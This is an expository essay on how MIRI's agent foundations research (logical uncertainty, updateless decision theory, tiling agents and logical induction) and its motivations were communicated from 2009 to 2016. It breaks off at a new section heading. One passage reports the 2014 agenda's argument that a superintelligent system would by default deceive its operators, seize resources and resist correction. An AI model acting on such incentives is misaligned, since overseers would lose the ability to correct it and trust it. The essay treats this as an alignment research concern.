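# How the reasons for agent foundations research have been passed on

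## What agent foundations is, and what a newcomer has to learn

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems, including those more capable than the people who build them, to pursue the goals that people intend. Agent foundations is the theoretical part of alignment research. Its researchers study what it means for an agent (anything that forms beliefs and acts towards goals) to reason and decide well, and they hope that understanding agents better will make alignment easier. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California.

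Agent foundations research produces definitions, theorems and puzzles about imaginary agents, which look like mathematics or philosophy and which anyone can read. The reasons for thinking that these results matter to alignment have mostly spread through conversations, workshops and forum posts among a few dozen people. It is an open question whether a newcomer could reconstruct those reasons from what is in writing.

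The field takes its name from a research agenda. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and argue that some of the theory needed to build one can be worked out now. The title came later than the text. According to a note of July 2016 on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI chose it to tell the agenda apart from a second one that it was about to pursue in parallel. Four of the agenda's topics make up its core:

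- World models: how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
- Decision theory: how an agent can work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take.
- Logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to statements that already follow from what one knows but are too costly to work out.
- Trust in successors: how an agent can have good grounds to rely on a smarter agent that it builds, when it cannot compute in advance what that agent will do.

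Other alignment researchers treat this as one approach among several. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses a survey's division of the alignment literature into five clusters and puts agent foundations under "foundational work", separate from research on present-day learning agents and on language models. According to the *Agent foundations* topic page on the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers post, some people think alignment requires clearing up these basic confusions about agents, while others prefer different approaches.

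### A digit of pi

A person who has not looked up the 87,653rd digit of pi would sensibly give a probability of about 0.1 to the claim that it is a 7, because there are ten digits and no evident reason to favour one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows in a few lines that classical probability theory does not permit that answer.

Call the claim φ. If φ is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Therefore P(φ) is at least P(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives P(not-φ) = 1, so P(φ) = 0. In both cases, P(φ) cannot be 0.1.

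Probabilities are called coherent if they respect every logical relation between statements. A coherent reasoner gives every provable statement probability 1 and every refutable one probability 0, so it must already know the digit. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a coherent reasoner is also certain of the output of any program that eventually halts, before anyone runs it. This is because Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove what that output will be.

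The trouble comes from a kind of uncertainty that probability theory was not designed to handle. If somebody tosses a coin behind a screen, an observer has to look to learn how it landed, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating on what they see. The digit can be worked out without observing anything, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation required. A modern computer can easily calculate this particular digit, but nobody has a feasible method for the 10^100th, and 0.1 still seems like the right probability.

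An obvious repair is to let the reasoner ignore an implication until it has found the proof. Philosophers have proposed versions of this since at least the 1960s. It permits a probability of 0.1, but it also permits 0.9 and gives no reason to prefer 0.1. About a tenth of the known digits of pi are 7s, which might supply a reason. But using that frequency requires saying which statements count as similar to φ, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe this requirement as difficult to state formally.

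### Theorem, problem, motivation, taste

A newcomer who works through this example can come away with several quite different things, and it is easy to take one for another.

The theorem is the easiest to pass on, because a reader with enough mathematics can check the proof without help. "Logical Induction", the 2016 paper, proves that there is an algorithm whose probability for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" settles at about 0.1 as n grows, provided that late digits are hard to predict. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it doesn't cover any particular digit, such as the 87,653rd, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical.

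A newcomer who knows the theorem still has to learn the problem statement, which kept changing. Soares and Fallenstein asked in 2014 how a limited reasoner could approximate a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories of logic, and what prior it should start from. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) asked for an algorithm that takes a number N and returns the probability that the Nth sentence is true. A year later the goal was to find probabilities that no efficient betting strategy could exploit without limit. The 2016 paper says it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution, and instead lists properties that a good reasoner ought to have. In a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties and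 report that they designed for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation. The other ten followed. The list does not explain how anyone guessed that those two were the ones to aim for.

A mathematically minded reader would start with *Logical Induction*, but its opening pages largely leave out the motivation, the chain of reasons that leads from a worry about AI to a question about digits. The paper opens with the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture, and with how much a new result on gaps between primes should raise one's confidence in the twin prime conjecture. A reader could take the whole paper for a contribution to the philosophy of mathematics.

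Research taste is judgement about which problems and partial results are worth pursuing. Of two people who have understood everything so far, one might try to make the algorithm faster, while the other asks whether a reasoner that assigns a probability of 0.1 today has grounds to trust the probability it will assign after another year of computing. Both are respectable projects. Soares and Fallenstein wrote down some of their own taste as four criteria: a problem should be tractable, have few others working on it, bear on aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general, and be unsafe to hand over to an AI. A faster algorithm looks weak on the third criterion, since it would help any system to reason. But such criteria are more useful for excluding problems than for choosing among the rest, and many questions about the digit meet all four.

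### From the digit to alignment

Nate Soares gave the shortest statement of the motivation in 2017, in a comment on a post by Daniel Dewey, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assessing MIRI's research. Soares wrote that MIRI worked on logical uncertainty for general reasons. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to cope with logical as well as empirical uncertainty, and people who want to be sure that the optimisation inside a system serves its operators' aims will need a broad understanding of how the system reasons about the world. The work was not motivated, he said, by a specific disaster that MIRI foresaw if developers failed to understand logical uncertainty.

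That is two sentences' worth of argument, and it has at least five links.

*Real reasoners are logically uncertain.* This is the safest of the claims. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone can know exactly which machine is in the box and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. An agent considering the consequences of a plan, or the effects of running a program, is in the same position. A sceptic could deny that such an agent must represent its uncertainty as probabilities, but could hardly deny that it is uncertain.

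The published work assumes that probabilities for sentences of formal logic are a good model of that uncertainty, though Soares did not list this as a premise in 2017. In 2014, he and Fallenstein had admitted that it "isn't clear to what degree" the formalism captures how a realistic agent would reason. They defended it as a starting point because the language of arithmetic can express a sentence that is true exactly when the ball lands in the top chute.

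*A general theory of good reasoning exists, and it will fit the systems that people actually build.* The argument for this is by historical analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player in terms of game trees and backtracking. No computer can search the full tree, but Soares and Fallenstein think those concepts are what make practical chess programs intelligible. In his comment, Soares also cited the usefulness of Bayesian ideas in machine learning. But these examples may have been picked after the fact because theory turned out to help. A trained system might guess digits well by methods that match no tidy theory. The published algorithm is far too inefficient to run, so it can help only by improving people's understanding.

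*Understanding how a system reasons helps people to direct it.* Alignment enters the argument only at this step, and the argument depends on this step most. The case for it starts from the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, meant to produce an oscillator, instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Nobody simulating only the parts of the circuit that seemed relevant would have predicted this. A reader can accept all this and still object that a theory of logical uncertainty is the wrong kind of understanding, because knowing why 0.1 is the right answer does not reveal what a system is trying to achieve. Or the reader may think that training on human judgements will be enough to direct a system without any such theory.

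*The understanding has to come early.* Soares expected that methods for directing a system's thinking at the right problem would be especially hard to improvise late in development, and that designers without the theory would have to guess at key decisions. The 2014 agenda acknowledges that technologies have often been applied before the theory behind them was developed, but claims that theory must come first where mistakes can cost lives. It also argues against leaving advanced AI to develop the theory, because it would be hard to ask a machine for good ways to revise one's confidence in claims without any grasp of probability theory. Whether the same worry applies to logical uncertainty depends on how well people could check the machine's answer.

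All of the doubts are worth taking seriously, and they compound. Someone who accepts the first two links and gives each of the other three an independent 70 per cent chance of holding should give the whole argument a chance of about 34 per cent. Two people can agree on nearly all of the argument and still disagree about whether to spend a career on it.

### Tacit knowledge

The chain can be written down in a page, yet people have found it hard to pass on. Part of what gets lost is what sociologists of science call tacit knowledge. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from skills such as riding a bicycle, which people have without being able to say how they do it. He extended the point to medical diagnosis, where a textbook list of symptoms is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, gave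 a broader definition that suits research, covering things that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. His case was a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck. A Moscow group had reported extremely long ringing for some twenty years, but no laboratory in the West could match it until the summer of 1999, after a Glasgow team had visited Moscow and a Moscow physicist had worked in Glasgow. The Russians hung the crystal from silk thread lubricated with pig grease, and Collins wrote in a summary that the exact way to do so was too subtle to describe. Some of his categories are less mysterious. Concealed knowledge is what people keep to themselves or have no room to print. In mismatched salience, the expert does not realise that the learner needs to hear a certain thing, and the learner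 does not know to ask.

Both apply to reasons as easily as to laboratory technique. A researcher who has discussed logical uncertainty for years may never think to tell a newcomer that the digit represents every consequence an agent doesn't have time to compute.

### What can come of an attempt to rebuild the motivation

An outsider who reads the written record to learn why anyone concerned about AI would study the digit may not find the reasons. This could easily happen to someone who read only the opening pages of the 2016 paper.

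An outsider may also find the reasons but misread them. One likely misreading is that MIRI expected an AI to do harm by misjudging some mathematical fact, the explanation that Soares set aside. Another is that developers were supposed to install the logical induction algorithm in their products. Dovetail, a research group in the field, says on its page *How theory can help AI safety* that people often struggle to see the use of theory because they look for a direct connection to the current state of affairs.

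A third outsider understands the argument but rejects it, perhaps because they doubt the step from understanding a system's reasoning to directing it. A fourth understands the argument and accepts it.

The reasons can be passed on successfully without the last of these. A student who can set out Zeno's argument that motion is impossible, and can say where it goes wrong, has learned the argument. Similarly, a critic who restates the case for studying logical uncertainty in terms that Soares would recognise, and then names the step that fails, has learned the whole case. If many careful readers did this, it would be evidence that the argument was flawed but well explained. A restatement that the argument's holders would reject does show that transmission failed, whether or not the reader agrees with the argument.

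A newcomer's acceptance of the reasons for agent foundations is not proof of understanding them. Collins found that the Glasgow physicists became convinced of the Moscow results after a few days in Russia, before they had seen a single high reading, because of their hosts' care and skill. They turned out to be right. But a newcomer who leaves a workshop persuaded that logical uncertainty matters may likewise have come to trust the people there without understanding their reasons well. One can check this, as with a critic, by asking the newcomer to lay out the chain of reasoning and identify its weakest step.

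A harder test is whether the reader, given a set of open problems, picks the ones insiders would pick. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* describes a field with no generally agreed set of concepts, theories or methods, so the reader cannot look up a standard list of next steps. According to Dovetail's *Deconfusion*, the field's researchers rely partly on strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, even though nobody has yet defined them. A reader could follow every link from the digit to alignment without having these intuitions. A critic who rejects the whole programme might still pass the test by correctly predicting which problem its researchers will turn to next, and passing would not show that the insiders' choices are good.

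## 2009 to 2016: from forum threads and workshops to published papers

Several problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda began as arguments on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, set up in 2009. MIRI was then called the Singularity Institute. Participants wrote a lot, but mostly for one another, and some of the discussion soon moved to places other readers could not see.

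### Decision theory on LessWrong

In *decision theory papers* (2002), a message to an email list, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked who else was interested in decision theory as it relates to the hypothesis that all possible universes exist. He recommended a paper in which the economist Barton Lipman modelled people with limited reasoning power as agents who do not know everything that follows from what they know. So Dai was interested in what agent foundations researchers now call logical uncertainty seven years before the LessWrong threads, and the reason he gave was not AI.

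The threads of 2009 were largely about how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. Soares and Fallenstein later illustrated the problem with a deterministic program that plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. In this game each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An agent that follows causal decision theory, the leading theory among philosophers, takes the action with the best causal consequences. Neither copy can physically affect the other, so such an agent defects. But the copies must make the same choice, and an agent that took this into account would cooperate.

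That observation is hard to turn into a general rule. The rule has to specify what else would change if a program's output were different from its actual one. An exact copy's output would change too, but it is less clear whether the same is true of a program that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time.

Yudkowsky had a theory for such cases, timeless decision theory, but he had only hinted at it on the forum. On 13 August 2009 Dai posted his own theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, explaining that he saw little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon. He also asked why Yudkowsky had not mentioned earlier that timeless decision theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, since this would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky answered with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which he described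 as "a list of starting ideas that you could use to recreate" the theory, given enough background knowledge. His one-sentence version was that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, but he thought a real explanation would take a small book.

Dai had thought about limited reasoners for years, which made him about as well prepared as any reader could be, but he could not tell from the hints what the theory was about until he asked.

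Dai's own proposal became known as updateless decision theory, and a puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows how it works. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that takes this as given sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. An updateless agent asks which policy would have been best before the toss. A policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays. An agent using timeless decision theory refuses. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between MIRI and Open Philanthropy, later theories replaced timeless decision theory because of failures like this.

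McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out the theory in a few lines of mathematics, including a correction that Dai had made in February 2010. The agent scores each policy f by

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over every way E that the world's history might go. U(E) is the value that the agent puts on that history, and M(f, E) is the probability of the history if the agent follows f. A policy assigns an output to every possible input. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest score before it receives any input, and when input X arrives it returns f*(X).

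Nearly all the difficulty is in M. In the coin puzzle, M has to supply the probability that the predictor's program outputs "will pay" if the agent's program maps heads to paying. That probability is about what a known computation will produce. Dai assigned the job to a "mathematical intuition module" without specifying how it would work. Someone who meets logical uncertainty here can see what it is for, because the decision theory cannot run without it. Its purpose is much harder to see in a paper that begins with prime numbers.

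### A private list and a newcomer's summary

In 2010 part of the conversation moved to a private mailing list called decision-theory-workshop. *Timeline of decision theory* records that the computer scientist Gary Drescher sent the list a problem named "agent simulates predictor" in April 2010. Because the list was private, the public did not see the problem until May 2011, when Vladimir Slepnev, another regular contributor, posted it.

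The problem is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers an agent two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed one holds $1 million only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the transparent one behind. In Drescher's version, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it to find out what it predicted. Once the agent knows the prediction, it has no reason to leave the $1,000. The predictor can work this out without much computation, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent's extra computing power therefore leaves it with less money. For thirteen months, anyone outside the list who was trying to improve on Dai's theory lacked one of the main objections to it.

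One LessWrong member thought the list had drawn attention away from the forum, and another had to ask who ran the list. Some contributors had little interest in writing for a wider audience, and one reported that drafting a full-length article on decision theory felt pointless and unpleasant.

In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a newcomer did try to explain the theory to others. The newcomer saw in Dai's post a fairly small "mathematical signal" that was in danger of being lost in "AI-noise", and set out to present the lesson about decision problems separately. This is a reasonable way to teach the theory, but the supposed noise included the reasons why someone designing an AI would want it, and a reader of the summary alone would not learn them.

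Others pressed Yudkowsky to publish formally. In the LessWrong thread *Has EY ever constructed AI of any form*, a commenter argued that most potential donors were not experts in AI or decision theory and had little except status to judge by. The same commenter had once circulated a cryptographic design only on a mailing list and a homepage, and it had received more than eighty citations. Informal publication can evidently work, though cryptographers presumably knew what a cryptographic design was for.

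### The tiling paper

MIRI's research workshops gave the work a more stable setting. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 LessWrong post, announced a draft paper of about 20,000 words and described its origins. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did the original research, then refined it substantially at a November 2012 workshop with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano, and further at another workshop in April 2013. The post credits the participants but does not describe the approaches they tried and dropped.

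Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper is about an agent that builds a successor, or rewrites itself, and wants the new version to keep the same goals. They call an agent's design "tiling" if the agent would approve building highly similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They began with agents that act only on proofs, which led them to the Löbian obstacle.

Let T be a formal theory that includes arithmetic. The parent agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action serves its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory.

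1. The successor is smarter, so the parent cannot list everything it will do. If the parent could do that, the successor would not be smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge.
2. The parent does know the successor's rule. If the successor takes some action b, then it has found a proof in T of the statement "b serves the goal". Call this statement φ.
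3. So the parent can conclude that T proves φ. It needs to conclude φ itself, that the action really does serve the goal.
4. To get from one to the other, the parent must be able to prove in T that "if T proves φ, then φ is true". It needs this for every action the successor might take.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. The parent can therefore vouch only for actions that it could have proved good without the successor.

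The theorem is surprising because anyone who relies on T seems to believe already that whatever T proves is true. The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, constructed so that T proves it equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proves ψ, it also proves that it proves ψ, and so it proves φ. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves that "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ". Suppose T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining these, T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore φ.

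Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows when φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and T can prove that claim only if it also proves 0 = 1.

The parent can avoid this problem by using a stronger theory than its successor. T₁ is T plus every statement of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T. Adding the corresponding statements about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. But each generation must then use a weaker theory than its parent, even though the system is supposed to improve with every rewrite. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve a line of ten successors, and the last of them, reasoning in T, cannot approve another like itself.

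The obstacle arises when every proposed rewrite must come with a proof of its safety. If the rewritten system will make new choices based on its own proofs, then proving the rewrite safe requires proving that those later proofs are reliable.

Löb's theorem can also help agents. Bárász, Christiano, Herreshoff and Yudkowsky, with Benya Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire, studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. Suppose each program cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. Both then cooperate, although each seems to be waiting for the other. If T proves that both cooperate, then each has the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate. T can prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem T proves that both cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein report that some such agents cooperate robustly in a single round without being exploitable.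 All four people credited with the tiling research in the 2013 announcement also worked on this result.

### Why self-modification was supposed to need proofs

The argument in the announcement of the tiling paper is about risks that accumulate. A system might rewrite itself many times, and some rewrites could change how it represents its goals. If each of these has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goals, the goals have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand such rewrites and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves a risk of this kind at every step, whereas a proof leaves only the risk that its axioms are false, which the system takes once rather than with each rewrite.

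According to the announcement, this claim applies only to certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development, and it relies on a computer chip being a highly predictable environment. The announcement describes the paper's content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but defends it with a chess analogy that later appeared in the 2014 agenda: anyone who could not describe a perfect player with infinite computing power would be too confused about chess to build one with finite computing power.

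Readers of the announcement immediately questioned the motivation. Some asked what "self-modifying" meant, since any agent that learns is changing itself, and even a calculator changes its internal state. One commenter then offered a reason for studying the problem that did not depend on rewriting code. A sophisticated agent should be able to foresee that new evidence will change its beliefs and improve its decisions. It would then seek information because it expected the information to help, not because a designer had given it a rule that information is good. On this account, the Löbian obstacle is about whether an agent can rely on its own future thinking, so two people could agree that the theorem mattered but have quite different reasons for thinking so.

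Another commenter doubted that the theorem mattered at all. The commenter said that one could model a self-improving AI as a set of agents that prove theorems, but also as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions by studying which settings win. The commenter asked why the paper's model was more likely to be relevant than the others, and suggested that there might be 10¹⁰ models about as likely. To the commenter, it seemed better to spread rationality and concern for global welfare, or to wait until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like.

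One of the paper's authors replied that when nobody knew how to approach a basic question, the way to begin was to formalise something. The author gave the example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which was useful partly because its critics could state exactly what was wrong with it, for instance that its goals could refer only to its own sensory data and not to the outside world. The author said that a list of five important properties that the tiling design lacked would likewise be "significant progress", and was surprised by how large the "communications gap" over how to start on a difficult problem seemed to be.

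The commenter understood the theorem and its intended application, but did not share the author's view that a formal model nobody believes in can be worth building because it makes its faults visible. The author's case for this view is plausible, and AIXI is a fair example. But it does not answer the objection, because the same case could be made for a formal model of a self-improving economy. The author readily accepted that such a model would be interesting.

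The order of the paper's chapters may have made matters worse. The first four deal with the Löbian obstacle, which the paper partly solves. According to the discussion under the announcement, the more important problem, getting agents that reason with probabilities to tile, comes in chapter 7, and the problem for agents with limited resources comes in chapter 8. The paper leaves both entirely open. A reader who stopped after the theorem would mistake the preparatory work on the Löbian obstacle for the paper's main point.

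Later work partly supports the doubt about proof-based agents. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents do tile, and Demski and colleagues sketch the first steps of a positive result for agents that maximise expected utility. But Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that many of the obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. Moving to probabilistic reasoning clearly matters, but it left the question of self-trust open. MIRI reported in 2018 that it had solved the original version of the tiling problem in an unreleased paper.

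### The 2014 agenda's own answer

By the end of 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had written a document for MIRI that tried to state the reasons for agent foundations research in one place. They argue that most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligent system would by default have incentives to take resources from people, deceive its operators and resist correction. They draw three challenges from this: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals, and getting the agent to cooperate while its programmers fix their mistakes.

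Most of the agenda concerns reliability, partly because Soares and Fallenstein found the most questions there that they could work on right away. Shorter sections cover the other two challenges, which are building agents that do not resist correction and working out how a system could learn what people value. Soares and Fallenstein admit that a more intuitive list would put more emphasis on constraining AI systems and learning values. A newcomer could therefore wrongly take a section's length as a sign of its importance.

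Their answer to "why these problems?" is that justified trust in a system requires understanding exactly what problem it is meant to solve and exactly why this particular system should be expected to solve it. The second part has to wait for a design, but work on the first is theoretical and can start immediately. A theory of logical uncertainty, for example, would define good reasoning under limited computation, and designers could later judge practical shortcuts against it.

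The agenda then takes up the objection that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general AI theory. Soares and Fallenstein concede that progress on them might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind, but they reply that the theory is needed to align a system but not to make it capable. Causal reasoning that leads an agent to defect against its own copy might still be good enough to support a smarter-than-human system. Developers might also reach superintelligence with methods that work for reasons nobody quite understands but, according to Soares and Fallenstein, they could not then align the result.

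This asymmetry is central to the document's argument, but the support for it is thin. The document argues well that people can build powerful systems without understanding them. It gives much less reason to think that people could not align such systems without this particular theory. MIRI also weakened the claim between versions. The introduction it first posted called a solid theoretical understanding of why one should trust a system "necessary", while the revised text calls it "important".

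Soares and Fallenstein argue for starting the research now because, although early work may turn out to be irrelevant, they judge that making no preparations is substantially riskier. They quote the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who warned in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were credible ways to make them safe. Soares and Fallenstein worry instead that society might fail to reject unsafe systems, or that someone might wrongly believe a system to be aligned.

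The agenda also explains how its topics depend on one another, which readers who came to the subject through a single paper would miss. An agent that models a world containing itself cannot compute all the consequences of its model, so it needs to handle logical uncertainty. An agent following Dai's theory also needs to, because it asks what other programs would do if its own program gave a different output. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a theory of logical uncertainty seems necessary for progress on both world models and decision theory.

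### Logical induction

In 2016 MIRI published its main result on that topic. Garrabrant and colleagues stopped trying to define the right probabilities directly and asked what would make a reasoner's probabilities hard to exploit. Their theory treats those probabilities as prices in a market.

Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent. Meanwhile a slow process proves theorems one after another, gradually settling which shares pay.

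A trader is a strategy that places orders each day in response to the prices. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with what has been proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed limit but rise without any upper limit, so that it risks only a finite amount for unbounded gain. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

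Garrabrant and colleagues present this as a weaker version of an old argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A logical inductor only has to avoid the Dutch books that an efficient algorithm can find, because avoiding all of them would require knowing all of mathematics.

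Suppose the market keeps pricing shares in "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents, for larger and larger n. A trader can sell one share for each digit. It receives 15 cents every time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains about 5 cents a share, or $50 over a thousand digits. If it keeps its bets small enough to survive an unlucky run of 7s, its profits will grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices cannot allow such profits. A trader could also profit by buying if the price stayed at 5 cents, so the price must approach 10 cents unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. If there were, a trader could use it, so prices would have to reflect it too. Traders' computing time must be limited because a trader with unlimited time could calculate every digit and buy only the winning shares.

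Related beliefs stay consistent for the same reason. If a program returns a single number, at most one of the claims "it returns 0" and "it returns 1" is true. If the prices of shares in these two claims added up to more than $1, a trader could sell one of each and profit whatever the program returned. Market prices can come to reflect this pattern across many programs well before anyone has run them.

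The proof that a logical inductor exists gives an algorithm for building one. The algorithm goes through the list of all efficient traders, gives each a budget to cap its losses, and combines them into one large trading firm. Each day it finds prices at which the firm's orders would earn almost nothing, however the open statements turn out. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because traders have to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. The firm's total gains therefore stay bounded. Any efficient trader that could exploit the market would make those gains unbounded, so none can.

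Logical inductors also come to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This takes up, in a probabilistic setting, the concern behind the tiling paper that a proof-based agent cannot establish that whatever it proves is true. It does not show that an agent using logical induction could safely build a successor. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm does not make decisions, even about what to think about next.

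The algorithm is impractical to run, and it may also take very long to reach good beliefs, since the known bounds on how fast it improves are poor. If someone replaced the prices on the first billion days with nonsense, the sequence of prices would still be a logical inductor, because a trader could make only a finite profit from those days. So the theory does not guarantee that a reasoner will have sensible beliefs by the time anyone needs them.

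### What the papers told their readers

How much a reader learned about alignment depended heavily on which text they opened. The 2014 agenda puts the argument in its first pages. According to its abstract, the tiling paper models self-modification in AI, but the argument about accumulating risk appears more fully in the forum announcement, and the best discussion of that argument's weaknesses is in the comments on the announcement.

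The 2016 logical induction paper opens with prime numbers rather than alignment, and places the work in a tradition of philosophers and logicians going back to I. J. Good in 1950. The abstract of the short version that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2017 describes logical inductors as "bounded reasoners" with desirable properties, and does not mention AI either. This is a complete and honest motivation for a reader interested in probability and logic, but MIRI had funded the work for a different reason. By contrast, Demski and colleagues opened the first section of their 2025 paper on tiling with the words "For safety purposes".

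Nate Soares, a co-author of both the agenda and the logical induction paper, later apologised for the pattern. In a footnote to MIRI's 2018 research update, he wrote that all the MIRI papers he had written for academic publication "do a pretty bad job of saying what I was previously confused about", and of explaining how the result showed that he had become less confused. He partly blamed the available venues, because he knew of none in AI where one could report having been confused about something and now being slightly less so. Such a result also tends to sound obvious once stated, which makes it hard to present as an achievement.

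In the same update, he did supply the missing account for logical induction. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how, even in principle, to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now they could. This change excited him more than any particular algorithm or theorem in the paper, though a reader of the paper would naturally judge the algorithm.

Soares also reported that he repeatedly found deep misunderstandings when he talked to people who had read some of the papers and tried to infer MIRI's motives. His report carries some weight because it reflects badly on his own work. But he does not describe the misunderstandings, and researchers can mistake disagreement for misunderstanding. The commenter who compared the tiling model to the Chinese economy understood the paper well but disagreed with it.

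### How MIRI found researchers

MIRI had ways other than papers to bring people in. By the mid-2010s it had a research guide that listed its problem areas, with textbooks for the mathematics behind each. MIRI advised prospective researchers to choose the problem that interested them most, and did not expect them to master the whole guide first. It considered understanding a problem a good sign, and having a new idea about it a better one. A public research forum, agentfoundations.org, carried technical posts. Outsiders could submit links to their own work, which appeared on the site after two upvotes.

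Anyone could use the guide and the forum, but getting a job at MIRI usually required taking part in person. Volunteers around the world organised local groups called MIRIx workshops, where participants studied MIRI's problems together, sometimes in someone's home. MIRI paid for expenses such as snacks, and people who did well could expect MIRI to notice. Candidates usually had to attend one of MIRI's own workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area before being hired, and MIRI paid for their travel, including international flights. A promising candidate might then spend part of each week on MIRI's research as a contractor before either side considered a full-time post. A summer fellows programme, aimed at mathematically minded people interested in agent foundations, took 30 fellows in 2018, alongside six interns.

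Soares himself started from a text. The LessWrong topic page *tiling agents* lists a walkthrough of the tiling paper that he posted in December 2013, with a less technical summary for other readers. About a year later he was the first author of MIRI's research agenda. He had evidently learned a great deal from the paper, though it is unclear from the dates how much he learned from its authors in person.

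MIRI looked for more than mathematical ability. Soares recalled in 2018 that it had formerly required an "extremely close fit" on research taste, and that it had known how to speed up its research only with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. Working together for months is a good way to detect such a fit because each side learns which questions interest the other, something an exam on the published theorems would not reveal.

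The process could teach taste as well as detect it, and outsiders can't easily tell which happened. A contractor who came to choose the same problems as MIRI's staff might have absorbed their reasons over many conversations, or might have been inclined that way from the start. Those who found the problems pointless presumably left early. MIRI also found it very hard to find a fundraiser who was good at talking to donors and deeply understood the problems it worked on, even though the job didn't require mathematical talent.

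## 2016 and 2017: outside reviewers look for the motivation

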